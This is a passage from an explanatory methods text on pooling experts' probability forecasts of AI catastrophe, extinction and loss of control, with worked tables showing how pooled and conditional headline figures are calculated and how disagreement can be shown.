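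When respondents may have defined a scenario differently, the researcher can ask what each person meant and publish a separate figure for each definition. The gap between the figures doesn't measure how much the definition matters, because people who use a broad definition may also have different views about AI from those who use a narrow one. If the researcher can contact the respondents again, it is better to ask everyone for a probability under each definition.

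### A procedure for a group forecast

The following steps avoid most of these problems:

1. Write a partition that covers every outcome the report will mention, and collect each person's probability for each case. If people answered other questions, work out which distributions fit their answers.
2. Ask people to resolve their own contradictions. If that isn't possible, correct their answers and keep the originals.
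3. Average the distributions arithmetically, with the same weight for a person in every case.
4. Calculate every headline figure from the pooled distribution, including the conditional ones.
5. Publish the spread of views and the individual distributions.

In the example below, the first person is the six-case forecaster, the second is more worried about takeover, and the third is a skeptic. As before, C is a global catastrophe, E is extinction and D is a loss of control.

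| Case | First | Second | Third | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E with D | 2% | 12% | 0.01% | 4.67% |
| E without D | 1% | 1% | 0.04% | 0.68% |
| C with D, but not E | 2% | 7% | 0.05% | 3.02% |
| C alone | 3% | 2% | 1.9% | 2.30% |
| D alone | 4% | 8% | 1% | 4.33% |
| None | 88% | 70% | 97% | 85.00% |

Every headline figure then follows by adding or dividing within a column.

| Headline | First | Second | Third | Pool |
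|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 3% | 13% | 0.05% | 5.4% |
| Global catastrophe | 8% | 22% | 2% | 10.7% |
| Loss of control | 8% | 27% | 1.1% | 12.0% |
| Catastrophe or loss of control | 12% | 30% | 3% | 15.0% |
| Extinction, given a catastrophe | 37.5% | 59% | 2.5% | 50% |

The pooled probability that a catastrophe ends in extinction is 50%, although the plain average of the three answers is 33%. Most of the pooled probability of catastrophe comes from the second person's forecast, so their view of what follows a catastrophe gets the most weight.

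If someone answered only a few questions, step 1 may leave many possible distributions. Linear programming can then find the lowest and highest pooled figures that fit everyone's answers. If the report also uses a single distribution for each person, perhaps by assuming that some outcomes are independent, it should state that assumption and show how much the headline figure changes without it.

Pooling also hides how much people disagree. In the example, the probabilities of extinction run from 0.05% to 13%, and none is close to the pooled 5.4%. Adamczewski recommends showing the range of the middle half of the answers. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance that AI will be able to automate all tasks or occupations by 2048, but the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. A range can still hide clusters that only a chart of the individual answers would show. On whether AI will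 be able to do every occupation by 2100, he found one large cluster of forecasts near 0% and another near 100%.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that policymakers can also ask experts for descriptions of uncertainty other than probabilities. When a survey does ask for probabilities, publishing each person's full distribution lets readers apply their own weights and definitions. A reader who considers only extinction relevant can use the first two rows, and one who distrusts the second forecaster can leave out that column, which lowers the estimated risk of extinction from 5.4% to 1.5%.
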